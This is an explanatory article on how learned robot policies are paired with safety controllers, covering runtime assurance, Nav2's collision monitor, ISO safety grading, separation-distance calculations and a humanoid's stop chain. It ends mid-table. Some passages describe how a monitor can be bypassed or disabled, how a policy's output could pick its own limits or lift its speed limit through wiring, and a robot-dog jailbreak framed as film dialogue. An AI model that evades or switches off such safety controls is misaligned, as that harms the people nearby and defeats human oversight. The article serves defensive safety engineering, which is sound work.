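# Learned Policies and Safety Controllers in Robots: The Interface as a Trust Boundary

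## Why robots pair a learned policy with a safety controller

Many robots now run two kinds of control software at once. A learned policy, trained from data or by trial and error, turns observations into actions to do a job such as folding laundry or carrying boxes across a warehouse. Nobody can fully specify or verify its behaviour in advance, so engineers pair it with a safety controller, a simpler, deterministic component (the same input always gives the same output). The safety controller keeps the robot within physical limits that an engineer has written down, and can limit, correct, replace or stop the policy's commands to do so.

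For decades, engineers gave industrial robots a fixed program, locked them in cages and worked out the risk from the path of the arm, as Barez (2026) recounts in *AI robots can go rogue*. That method requires the path to be known beforehand. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, a learned policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot motions, generates the path as it runs. One such model, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. An engineer cannot read through them to find the part that makes the robot avoid people, and so has to run the model and watch what the robot does.

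### Why testing is not enough

Testing a learned policy until its safety is established would take too long. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), so being 95% sure that the true rate is below λ takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that commercial aviation demands strict safety evidence for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Testing to that limit would take three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for one machine. Few robots have to meet the aviation limit, but even a limit a thousand times less strict would take 340 years, and the test would have to start again each time the policy was retrained.

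The calculation also favors testing by assuming that test hours resemble hours in service, which may not be true for a robot in a home or a hospital. Kim and colleagues point out that tasks and surroundings there are effectively unbounded, that rare failures dominate the risk, and that real-world training data seldom include catastrophes. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) hold that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely, because information can be lost or distorted at each step from sensors through perception and planning to motion.

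Kim and colleagues grant that training a policy to be safe improves its typical behaviour, but they object to relying on training alone because, when it fails, nothing outside the model can stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. They support this architectural argument more with worked scenarios than with measurements, but its premise that a component cannot serve as an independent check on itself is hard to dispute.

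### Stop, switch or correct

Engineers use the term runtime assurance for keeping a system safe by monitoring and overriding an unverified controller while it runs, instead of proving that controller safe beforehand. In the scheme described by Hobbs and colleagues, the safety mechanism receives the machine's state and the main controller's command, and outputs the command that the machine will carry out. The two commands are usually identical. The mechanism is appealing largely because it requires no information about how the main controller works. Checking the mechanism therefore does not get harder as the learned policy grows, and developers can retrain the policy without repeating the check. Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

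A safety controller needs a safe set to determine when to step in. This is the set of states from which the robot can still be kept within its safety limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but no driver could stop it in time. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest possible braking, the car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it is in the safe set only while v² ≤ 2ad. Doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. The controller must start braking while the car is still in the safe set, because after that even the strongest braking cannot prevent a crash.

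The simplest intervention is to stop the machine. This brings it to a safe state, the condition chosen for when something has gone wrong, such as standing still with power removed. Stopping works well for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, which stays put, but badly for a fixed-wing aircraft, which must keep moving to stay in the air. It can also work badly indoors. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot that freezes halfway across a kitchen, holding a hot pan, because a child has walked in.

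A safety controller can also switch to a trusted backup controller when the monitor predicts that the learned policy is about to take the robot out of the safe set. The ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter takes over from human pilots in the same way, rolling the wings level and pulling up when the projected recovery path would meet the terrain. The rules for when to take control and when to hand it back also need careful design. Alternatively, the safety controller can change the policy's command as little as possible to keep the robot in the safe set. This kind of controller is called a safety filter, and it solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Switching is easier to build and understand, but Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt changes of command can wear out actuators. Correction is smoother but requires more computation.

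All three interventions act on motion, but safety depends on more than motion. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A safety controller that measures only positions, speeds and forces will allow both pours.

### The guard on a trust boundary

The safety controller sits at what computer security calls a trust boundary, a line in a system where data or commands pass between parts trusted to different degrees and so must be checked. MITRE, the American organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, describes it as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and validation logic to let data across safely. In a robot, the learned policy's commands start on the untrusted side, and the motors are on the other.

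Engineers have long asked what properties a guard at such a boundary needs. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs. The mechanism had to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson then assessed a commercial operating system of the day against these requirements. The hardware it ran on confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system did work on the user's behalf. Even if the operating system itself counted as the guard, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check completely.

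Nav2, widely used open-source navigation software for wheeled robots, includes a collision monitor that illustrates the structure of a safety controller. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* describes it as an independent node that filters velocity commands. In a warehouse robot, a learned policy might supply those commands. The monitor uses laser scans or other range data to look for obstacle points inside zones drawn around the robot. Depending on the zone, it stops the robot, slows it, caps its speed, or keeps it a set number of seconds from a collision. The documentation states that the node has no hard real-time safety certification, so it should not be used in place of a certified safety controller.

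"Always invoked" means that every command passes through the safety check before it reaches the wheels. Nav2's monitor receives commands on one message channel and sends checked commands out on another, so any program that can write to the second channel can bypass it. Watching the first channel would not reveal the bypass. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) argues that, for AI agents in general, a log of the normal path looks the same whether the agent behaved safely or a bypass went unnoticed. Nav2 also lets designers add a step to the robot's task plan that turns the monitor on or off, and the example in the *ToggleCollisionMonitor* documentation turns it off. Designers may need this because a docked robot can be inside one of its own stop zones. Anderson's rule for such cases is that any program allowed to run while the check is suspended becomes part of the guard and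 must meet the same demands. By that rule, the warehouse robot's whole task plan needs checking.

A guard is tamper-proof when nothing on the untrusted side can alter its program, its limits or its inputs. In a robot, the limits are the likely weak point. Nav2 lets designers have the monitor choose a zone based on the commanded velocity, so that a fast robot gets a bigger zone. This is sensible, but it lets the learned policy's output select the rule the monitor applies to it. If the policy suddenly commands a very low speed, the monitor uses the small zone while the robot is still moving fast.

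In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) built a monitor for robots working beside people that is small enough for a computer to check proofs about it. The monitor sorts each situation into one of four risk levels and responds with one of four actions: continue, slow down, make a protective stop (a stop that a safety function triggers automatically) or make an emergency stop. Rashid proved that the monitor lets the robot continue only when the risk level is "safe", and that it always picks the mildest action its policy allows. The proofs hold for every possible choice of thresholds, even a stopping distance of zero, so whoever installs the monitor still has to choose sensible ones. The proofs also don't cover sensor readings, and Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot.

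The comparison with 1972 is limited because a robot is still moving after a command is refused, whereas a file simply stays closed when a reference monitor refuses a request. A robot therefore needs both a reference monitor and runtime assurance. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) takes the checking of every request and the protection of the checker from the reference monitor, and the relation between an untrusted controller, a monitor and a fallback from runtime assurance.

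### What crosses the interface

Commands are only part of the traffic between a learned policy and a safety controller. The Nav2 robot has six kinds of traffic, most of which appear in the settings that Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* lists.

| What crosses | Direction | In the Nav2 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | From the policy to the safety controller, then to the motors | Desired velocity in, checked velocity out |
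| State estimates | From sensors and localisation software to the safety controller, often to the policy as well | Laser scans, point clouds, the robot's own estimate of its movement |
| Timing signals | Both ways | The age of the newest sensor reading; a heartbeat every 0.25 seconds |
| Settings | From people or other software to the safety controller | Speed limits and zone shapes; shapes can change while the robot runs |
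| Authority to change mode | From people or other software to the safety controller | The service that turns the monitor on and off |
| Record of interventions | From the safety controller outwards | An optional message naming the active zone and its action |

By default, the monitor accepts sensor data up to two seconds old and stops the robot if nothing newer arrives. At one metre per second, a robot whose scanner has failed can therefore travel two metres without new data before it begins to stop. The example configuration in the same documentation shortens the laser scanner's limit to 0.2 seconds, which reduces that distance to 20 centimetres. Setting the limit to zero turns the check off.

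The record of interventions is easy to leave out, and Nav2 publishes none unless someone names a channel for it. Without that record, an engineer reviewing a month of smooth driving cannot tell whether the policy was good or the monitor was correcting a bad one every few minutes. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce for the F-16 system include data on every activation. They also include an off switch and a choice of protection level for the pilot, so the pilot's settings and mode authority cross that interface too.

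Both sides need to interpret each item the same way. Zheng and colleagues want designers to write down units, coordinate systems, how long a reading stays valid, how uncertain it is, and what a component should send when it cannot determine a value. The last matters most for safety. For example, a perception program that has lost track of a person should report "unknown" rather than an empty floor.

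### Faults and attacks

A trust boundary can be violated accidentally, as when a cable works loose, or deliberately, as when somebody pulls it out. Early computer designers planned for accidents, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, found that their systems gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones.

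Safety engineers largely reason with failure rates. If each of two sensors fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. This calculation doesn't hold for attacks, because a trick that fools one sensor will probably fool an identical one beside it at the same moment. An attacker can also get past the usual checks by sending plausible values on time, since heartbeats catch components that have stopped working and range checks catch absurd values. An attacker may even want to trigger a stop, which safety engineers treat as the cautious response. Anyone who can block the Nav2 robot's scanner can halt the robot whenever they like.

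Testing also provides much weaker evidence about security than about random faults. Failure-free hours help bound the rate of random faults, as the 3/λ rule shows. But if a hired team tries to break into a system and fails, Anderson considers the system's security unknown, because a better team might succeed. Security engineers therefore start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want.

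Safety controllers have weaknesses too. The reference monitor assumes that the hardware works, that users have proved who they are, and that nobody has interfered with communications, but worn brakes and dirty lenses are common on robots. Some attacks also never trigger the safety controller. Barez and colleagues got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as places to put an explosive by presenting the request as dialogue for a film. Walking up to a crowd without bumping into anyone would satisfy any collision check. *AuthGuard-R*, a 2026 robot design, addresses such attacks with two separate gates, so that a command must be both physically safe and part of the mission that an authorised person signed. It treats camera text, speech and retrieved documents as information that can never grant permission.

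### Four questions for any such robot

Readers can judge how reliable a pairing is by asking what crosses the interface, who owns it, how people test it, and what can defeat it. The table above shows what crosses the interface on the Nav2 robot.

Ownership covers who sets each item, who may change it and who is responsible when it is wrong. The Nav2 developers wrote the monitor but supply no default zones, and the software reports an error until somebody draws them. That is the job of the integrator, the company that combines robot, tools, sensors and software into a working installation and assesses its risks. If another company trains the policy and later releases a faster version, it is not obvious who should redraw the zones.

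Nav2 publishes processing times for its monitor, from about 4 milliseconds for a laser scan to about 20 for a dense point cloud in the slowest case. These times show that the monitor is fast, but not that its zones are large enough for this robot to brake in time on this floor. Testing that requires trials with the loaded robot, including some with a sensor unplugged.

By default, a zone in the safety controller reacts only when at least four obstacle points fall inside it, so a thin table leg that returns three will not slow the robot. A careful integrator might find this fault. An attacker who can reach the toggle service can also turn the controller off with one message.

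## A factory robot arm behind a safety-rated controller

Factories have long run robot arms with separate safety controllers, and engineers have detailed rules for doing so. For example, an arm might pick metal parts out of a bin and lay them on a tray for a worker. A learned policy on an ordinary computer uses camera images to choose each motion. A safety controller in the robot's cabinet enforces limits on speed, position and force. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the open front of the cell, signals the safety controller when somebody reaches in.

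### From the policy to the motors

Suppose the policy sends a new target position for the gripper 20 times a second. If each target is 60 mm beyond the last, the commanded speed is 1.2 metres per second. The robot's ordinary controller calculates how each joint must turn to reach the target, and electronic drives supply the current that turns the motors.

The safety controller can act at several points on this route. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* lists the limits that the manufacturer builds into its arms: joint position and speed, tool position and angle, overall speed, force, momentum, power, and the time and distance the arm needs to stop. As the gripper nears a safety plane, a virtual boundary defined by the integrator, the arm slows in time to stop before it. If the arm presses on something, a cap on joint torque limits the force. With a speed limit of 1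 metre per second, the arm will not carry out the 1.2-metre command as sent. According to the company's *Safety Functions Table*, the controller stops the arm to prevent it from exceeding the limit, with a tolerance of 50 mm per second. The controller can also cut power to the motors, after which no command from the policy has any effect.

This arrangement meets Anderson's "always invoked" requirement more closely than the Nav2 monitor does. The safety controller measures the arm's motion and can cut its power, so the same limits still apply to a program that commands the joints by another route. The light curtain's signal goes straight to the safety controller, so the policy cannot delay or edit it.

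The gripper is an exception. Universal Robots warns that its safety system does not protect or monitor the tool at the end of the arm, and a stop triggered by the light curtain does not change the tool's electrical signals. An "open" command from the policy can therefore reach the gripper without any safety check.

Engineers sort stops into three categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately.
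- **Category 1** brakes the arm under control and then removes the power.
- **Category 2** brakes the arm under control and leaves the power on, while the safety controller checks that the arm stays still.

Universal Robots uses a category 1 stop for the emergency-stop button and a category 2 stop for the light curtain. A detected fault in the safety system triggers a category 0 stop. An arm bolted to the floor can tolerate any of the three, but a humanoid robot falls over if it loses power mid-step.

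A category 2 stop lets work resume quickly, which suits a cell where a worker reaches in every few minutes. A fixed program then continues from where it left off, but a learned policy may have kept producing targets during the stop, or may restart from an image in which the worker's hand is still on the tray. The integrator has to decide which commands to discard. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to act at random points in a task and comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan, because stopping halfway can create new risks. In this cell, the arm might stop while holding a heavy part over the tray.

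### How engineers grade a safety function

A safety function, such as stopping the arm when something breaks the light curtain, covers the complete chain from sensor to response. Its grade depends on how the designers built the chain and how often it is likely to fail dangerously, leaving people unprotected. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sets out the quantities that go into the grade under ISO 13849-1.

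The category (a different scale from the stop categories) describes the chain's structure. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and category 2 adds regular tests of that channel. Category 3 normally has two channels, so that no single fault disables the function. A category 4 chain must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the equipment itself detects, for example by comparing its two channels. Ding and colleagues cite a reference design with coverage of at least 99%.

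Two channels help less if one cause, such as overheating, can disable both. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and a redundant design must score at least 65 points on a checklist of precautions against it. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours. If 10% of those failures disable both channels, the pair fails about once in ten million hours, even if two independent faults almost never coincide. Ding and colleagues use 10% as a conservative figure.

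Designers combine these quantities with the components' expected lifetimes to obtain a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), which gives the performance level (PL).

| Performance level | PFH | Average time to a dangerous failure, at the worst end of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | about 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 years |
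| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |

Universal Robots rates its safety functions at PL d, category 3, each with a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a function would run continuously for at least 630 years, on average, before failing dangerously. A thousand arms running day and night could have up to 1.6 such failures a year in each function. A failure can injure someone only if a person needs the protection before anyone notices that it has failed.

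A chain's failure probability is the sum of its parts' failure probabilities. Ding and colleagues describe a Siemens emergency-stop design in which detecting the button press contributes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, evaluating the signal 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and two contactors (heavy-duty switches that cut the power) 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total of about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ meets PL e. Replacing the contactors' value with the Universal Robots figure raises the total to about 1.86 × 10⁻⁷, and the chain drops to PL d.

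This calculation does not include the learned policy, which needs no failure rate as long as it stays outside the safety function. If an integrator removed the light curtain and let the policy judge from its own camera whether a worker was present, the policy would become part of the safety function. The integrator would then need a failure rate for the policy, which nobody can supply. The PFH also covers only equipment failures, so it does not account for a speed limit that somebody has set too high, even if the equipment enforces that limit exactly as configured.

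### What ISO 10218 requires

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as sold, which it treats as partly completed machinery (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished application, including the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery, all of which the integrator must make safe (ISO, 2025). IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) reports that experts from more than 20 countries spent close to eight years on the revision.

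The 2011 edition required PL d and category 3 for safety functions across the board. The new one lists the functions and gives each a default level. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* puts the number of required safety functions in Part 1 at more than 20, up from just a few. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives several of the defaults in Part 2:

| Safety function | What it must do | Default level |
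|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous machine functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazardous functions that devices such as light curtains guard | PL d |
| Enabling function | Trigger a protective stop when a worker near the arm releases, or squeezes too hard, a switch held halfway | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keep the arm at or below 250 mm per second | PL d |

The emergency stop's default level is low because the stop depends on somebody noticing the danger and pressing a button. For that reason, Universal Robots tells customers not to use it as a safeguard. A designer may change a default level after a fuller risk assessment. Where the requirement used to be PL d with category 3, KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists two alternatives from a parallel grading scheme. Designers can show that the hardware tolerates one fault, or that its PFH is below 4.43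 × 10⁻⁷.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes by mass, speed and the force they can exert. Very weak robots fall into Class I and usually need only PL b, according to IBF Solutions. Most industrial arms fall into Class II. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers in the European Union who follow either part of the standard have been presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers.

Cybersecurity is new in this edition. Part 1 has one clause on it for the robot's design and another for the instruction handbook, and Part 2 has one for the integrator. ISO includes cybersecurity in Part 1 only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". On that wording, Part 1 covers an intruder who raises a speed limit but not one who copies production data. A learned policy adds to the integrator's cybersecurity work, since it usually comes with an extra computer and a network connection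 for updates.

Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", because ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative. An arm that is safe when holding a foam block may be dangerous when holding a blade. Part 2 sets contact limits for applications where the arm may touch people, a method known as power and force limiting. The limits for clamping a body part that cannot get away differ from those for briefly pushing one that can. Part 2 also sets separate limits for force, which matters most in broad contact, and pressure, which matters most at edges.

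### How far away the arm must be

A light curtain protects people only if the arm can stop before they reach it. The traditional formula for the separation distance S is

S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, which is 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 mm per second for a reaching arm. T is the time from detection until the robot arm is no longer dangerous, and C is how far a hand can get through the curtain before the curtain detects it. Ding and colleagues give C as 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the thickness in millimetres of the thinnest object that the curtain reliably detects.

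The 2024 edition of the placement standard, ISO 13855, splits C into two terms. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. D_DS covers reaching past the device, and Z is a margin for effects such as measurement error and fading brakes. The example below sets Z to zero, but a real installation would often need a nonzero Z.

If the curtain detects objects 30 mm thick, C = 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. Ding and colleagues give 11 ms for their light curtain to respond, up to 10 ms for the input module and up to 40 ms for the safety computer. For the arm, this example uses 400 ms, which Universal Robots (2017) gave as a realistic maximum for two of its older models. T is then 461 ms. At the reaching speed, S is 2,000 × 0.461 + 128 = 1,050 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the standard allows the walking speed instead, provided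 that S does not drop below 500 mm. At that speed, S is 1,600 × 0.461 + 128 ≈ 866 mm.

A heavier part takes longer to stop. With the same braking torque, a joint's braking time is proportional to its rotational inertia, and a part of mass m held at distance r from the joint adds mr². Suppose the arm's own inertia is 6.4 kg·m² and it holds a 5 kg part 0.8 metres out, for a total of 9.6 kg·m². A 10 kg part raises the total to 12.8 kg·m², a third more. If braking took 300 of the original 400 ms, it now takes 100 ms longer, and the curtain has to move back by 160 mm. The integrator could instead leave the curtain in place and run the arm at three-quarters of its speed. The stopping-time limit on a Universal Robots arm automatically slows the arm whenever it could not otherwise stop in time.

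| Situation | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| Arm stops in 400 ms | 461 ms | 866 mm |
| Heavier part adds 100 ms | 561 ms | 1,026 mm |
| Single failure adds 500 ms | 961 ms | 1,666 mm |
| Arm stops in 1,250 ms | 1,311 ms | 2,226 mm |

Epson tells buyers of its arms, in *Appendix C*, to add the 500 ms when they allow for a single failure. The 1,250 ms is Universal Robots' figure for the absolute worst case, when all joint monitoring fails at once. The company rated that figure at category 3 and the 400 ms figure at category 2, both at PL d. The curtain's position therefore depends heavily on which faults the integrator allows for, and an integrator who quotes category 3 with the 400 ms figure has wrongly combined the category from one rating with the time from the other.

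All these distances assume a dangerous area that stays put. If the whole robot moves, for example on a wheeled base, the formula gains a term S_M for the distance the robot covers before it stops. Pilz gives it in the form

S_M = v₀T − ½bt_m² + ½at_c²

Here v₀ is the robot's starting speed, b its braking deceleration, t_m the time the machine takes to stop mechanically, a its possible acceleration and t_c the response time of the safety control system. A robot that moves steadily at 1 metre per second and brakes evenly over 400 ms has b = 2,500 mm/s² and a = 0. S_M is then 461 − 200 = 261 mm, and S grows from 866 to 1,127 mm if nothing else changes. A learned policy might be accelerating the robot when the person appears, so an integrator who sets a to zero needs a limit that prevents the robot from accelerating. Part 2 of ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of moving an arm on such a base.

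The formula in ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024) does not account for running, jumping or falling, whichever arm is used. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.4 metres while the arm in the first row was stopping.

Some cells slow the arm when a person approaches and stop it only if the person comes close. This is called speed and separation monitoring, and it requires a sensor that detects how near the person is. Switching to slower settings also takes time. Universal Robots allows up to 500 ms for the switch after an outside signal, and a walking person covers 800 mm in that time, so the slowdown zone has to extend well beyond the stop zone.

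### What the safety controller does not measure

As with Barez's kettle, the safety controller cannot detect whether the arm's load is dangerous. It has information about the load only if someone has entered it as numbers. Part 2 of the ISO standard contrasts a small, harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large, harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A controller that measures only motion and force would restrict the arm more when it carried the tissues.

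A force limit does not protect people from a sharp tool, because injury depends on pressure. A force of 100 newtons spread over a 10 cm² pad gives 10 newtons per square centimetre. On a 0.1 cm² edge, the same force gives 1,000. The joint torques are the same in both cases. If the policy picks up a part by the wrong end and leaves a burr pointing outwards, the pressure rises a hundredfold while the force stays within the limit.

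Hot liquid is a harder case because it can injure someone the arm never touches. Part 2 excludes loads such as molten metal and acids, and the separation distances in ISO 13855 don't account for ejected material or heat. Even a cold metal part can cross the curtain. If the gripper opens while moving horizontally at 2 metres per second, 1.2 metres above the floor, the part falls for about half a second and lands nearly a metre away, beyond the curtain that the integrator placed at 866 mm. No safety check examined the gripper command that released it.

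The arm may pick up the wrong object without breaking any limit. Gill-Lakhowal notes that a safe action can still be unauthorised. For example, the arm could gently hand the worker a part from a rejected batch.

A payload outside the declared range is a subtler problem because it makes the controller's own measurements wrong. Universal Robots' arms limit force by calculating how much torque each joint may apply, which depends on the weight in the gripper. If the setting says 2 kg and the policy has picked up 6 kg, the extra 4 kg weighs about 39 newtons, more than the 25-newton tolerance on the force limit. When the arm presses down on a hand, part of that weight adds to the squeeze without showing up as motor torque, so the arm could press 39 newtons harder than its limit allows. The predicted stopping time would also be too short.

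Other devices can cover some of these gaps. A scale under the bin or a force sensor in the wrist can reject heavy parts, a solid screen can stop thrown ones, and a spring-loaded gripper can keep its hold when the power fails. Each is a separate safety measure that somebody has to choose, grade and test.

### When the path is no longer known

With a fixed program, integrators can see where the arm might trap a hand, which way the tool points at each moment and how fast the arm moves when it is nearest the worker. If a learned policy replaces the program, they lose the basis for those judgements, even if the arm, the safety controller and its settings stay the same.

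If the integrator measured the light curtain's 866 mm distance from the nearest point on the programmed path, that distance may be too short once a learned policy replaces the program. For example, the arm might reach 400 mm further towards the worker for a part that has rolled away, leaving the curtain 466 mm from the danger. A hand can travel 128 mm before the curtain detects it, so a person walking in would reach the danger about 210 ms after detection, but the arm needs 461 ms to stop. This can happen without any component failing and while the light curtain still has its PL d.

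A safety plane at the edge of the old path, with another 40 mm allowed for the plane's tolerance, would have prevented this. The general remedy is to turn each assumption that used to rest on the program into a limit that the safety controller enforces, or else to assess the worst case if the assumption fails. Tool angle, speed and reach work well as limits, but the safety controller has no setting for the order in which the arm does things, the object it picks or the moment it opens the gripper.

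Testing has to change in the same way. Pilz says to use the highest of ten measurements of the response time, but a learned policy has no single cycle to measure. Epson's *Appendix B* gives stopping times and distances at 33, 66 and 100% of speed, payload and arm extension, which makes 27 combinations. An integrator can test a similar set of combinations and place the curtain for the worst result, regardless of which motions the policy uses most. For contact forces, the integrator would have to find every place within the arm's limits where it could trap a hand, instead of the few along one path. Designing for these worst cases will usually mean a slower arm or a bigger cell.

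Retraining the policy still does not require rechecking the safety controller itself. But ISO counts the task program and the workpieces as part of the application, and a new version of the policy may grip parts differently or pick up things that the old one ignored. The integrator therefore needs to review every assumption in the risk assessment that no enforced limit backs up, though good limits can keep that list short.

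### Who sets the limits

The robot maker designs the arm's safety functions, grades them and supplies the stopping data. It also sets some limits that customers cannot access, such as the internal torque limit that Universal Robots sets for each joint at the factory. The maker does not know what the arm will carry or who will stand beside it, so its certificate covers only the arm.

The integrator assesses the finished application, chooses the tool and the guards, calculates the separation distance, enters the speed, force, position and payload settings, and tests the result. Universal Robots warns that hazards can remain if the settings differ from those the risk assessment calls for. The user is usually the factory that employs the workers. It trains them, maintains the cell and runs it within the limits the integrator set. ISO notes that users can also take on other roles. If a factory's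 technician fits a longer gripper or raises a speed limit, the factory is doing an integrator's job and needs to repeat the relevant part of the assessment.

The company that trains the policy fits most naturally into this scheme as a supplier to the integrator. It may know more than anyone about what the arm is likely to do, but it has no reason to hold the password to the safety settings. If it wants a higher speed limit to shorten cycle times, it should have to ask the integrator, who would recalculate the separation distance before changing the limit. European law adds duties for each of these companies.

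Dividing the duties achieves little if the software doesn't enforce the division. In *Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark model the threats to a cell where an arm carries metal parts to a welder. They distinguish the operator, who runs the cell, from the developer, who reprograms it and has administrator rights. The threats include an intruder changing the configuration and a legitimate user changing it by mistake. They also note that add-on programs for Universal Robots' arms run with unlimited privileges, and that outside software can write to some of the robot's registers and outputs without authentication.

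Policy developers are likely to use this kind of route to connect their software to an arm. An integrator can run the policy on a separate computer, under an account that can only send motion targets. The integrator should also check the wiring. If an output that the policy can write feeds the input that switches the arm out of its reduced-speed settings, the policy can lift its own speed limit without needing the password.

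## A humanoid that cannot be made safe by cutting its power

As a last resort, a factory arm's safety controller can cut the power, and the arm stays where it is. A standing humanoid keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints, so without power it falls over, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop.

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens published a study of how far ordinary factory safety equipment can make such a robot safe. They call a machine fail-passive if losing power makes it safe. Humanoids are safe only while they have power and a working controller, and there is no certified way to stop them. They call this lack the fail-passive gap.

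### From the light curtain to the balancing policy

The robot is a Unitree G1 working in a cell 3 by 1.5 metres. It walks between two stations along a conveyor, picks up a one-inch cube and puts it down. The conveyor closes off most of the cell's edge, and a light curtain covers the one open side.

When someone breaks the beams, the curtain signals an input module, which passes the signal to a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a factory-control computer certified for safety functions. The PLC sends a stop message over industrial Wi-Fi. A program on the robot's own computer receives it and commands the balancing policy, the software that makes the robot walk, to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot stays in place until an operator clears the opening and confirms a reset.

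The stop message uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that treats the network as untrusted. Each message carries a sequence number and a checksum, and the receiver's watchdog timer expires if no valid message arrives in time, so lost or garbled messages lead to a stop. These checks are meant for accidents, and because the checksum uses no secret key, an attacker with access to the network could calculate a valid one. Jamming the radio would also halt the robot, much as blocking the scanner halts the Nav2 robot, but stopping might make this robot fall.

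In the arm's cell, the safety controller can act on the motors whatever the policy commands. In the humanoid, the certified equipment sends the stop message to the balancing policy, which alone can stop the legs. The message crosses the trust boundary in the wrong direction, from the trusted side to the untrusted one.

Neither of the two links on the robot, the receiving program and the balancing policy, has a safety rating. The program runs on an ordinary Linux computer. The policy is Unitree's proprietary software, and nobody has established how it behaves under faults. Putting a standard industrial program on the robot gives engineers a well-defined place to hand over the stop command. If the policy fails to execute that command, however, the program cannot safely cut the power instead.

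### A chain with no failure rate

For comparison, Ding and colleagues use the Siemens emergency-stop design described earlier, in which two contactors remove the power and the whole chain has a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. In the humanoid's cell, a radio link, a receiving program and a balancing policy replace the contactors. Nobody has a failure rate for that combination, so nobody can calculate a total for the cell, however reliable the light curtain and the PLC are.

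The comparison does indicate how reliable the missing part would have to be. Detecting and evaluating the demand use up 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ of the 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour that PL e allows, so the robot's part could fail dangerously at most about once in 10.6 million hours. By the 3/λ rule, demonstrating that through operation alone would take about 32 million hours without a dangerous failure.

Agility Robotics, an American company whose Digit humanoids work in warehouses and factories, had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the record would show only that the dangerous failure rate is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is in the range for PL a.

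### How far away people must stay

Ding and colleagues divide the robot's response into six steps.

| Step | Time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms | Settings |
| Safety PLC completes its cycle | 15 to 40 ms | Measurement |
| Stop message crosses the radio link | 30 to 39 ms, with a watchdog limit of 192 ms | Measurement for the delay, settings for the limit |
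| Program on the robot handles the message | 5 to 20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 ms | Measurement from video |

The highest values add up to 1,120 ms if the message takes 39 ms, and to 1,273 ms if it takes as long as the watchdog allows. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the lower sum, although they also describe the watchdog limit as the upper bound on the radio delay. The higher sum is the better basis for placing a curtain, since the radio may fail just as somebody walks in.

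The table below uses the separation formula to convert these times into distances, with the same walking speed and 30 mm curtain as the arm's cell. The last two rows are for a robot that walks towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second and brakes evenly over the final second.

| Situation | With 39 ms for the radio | With the 192 ms watchdog limit |
|---|---|---|
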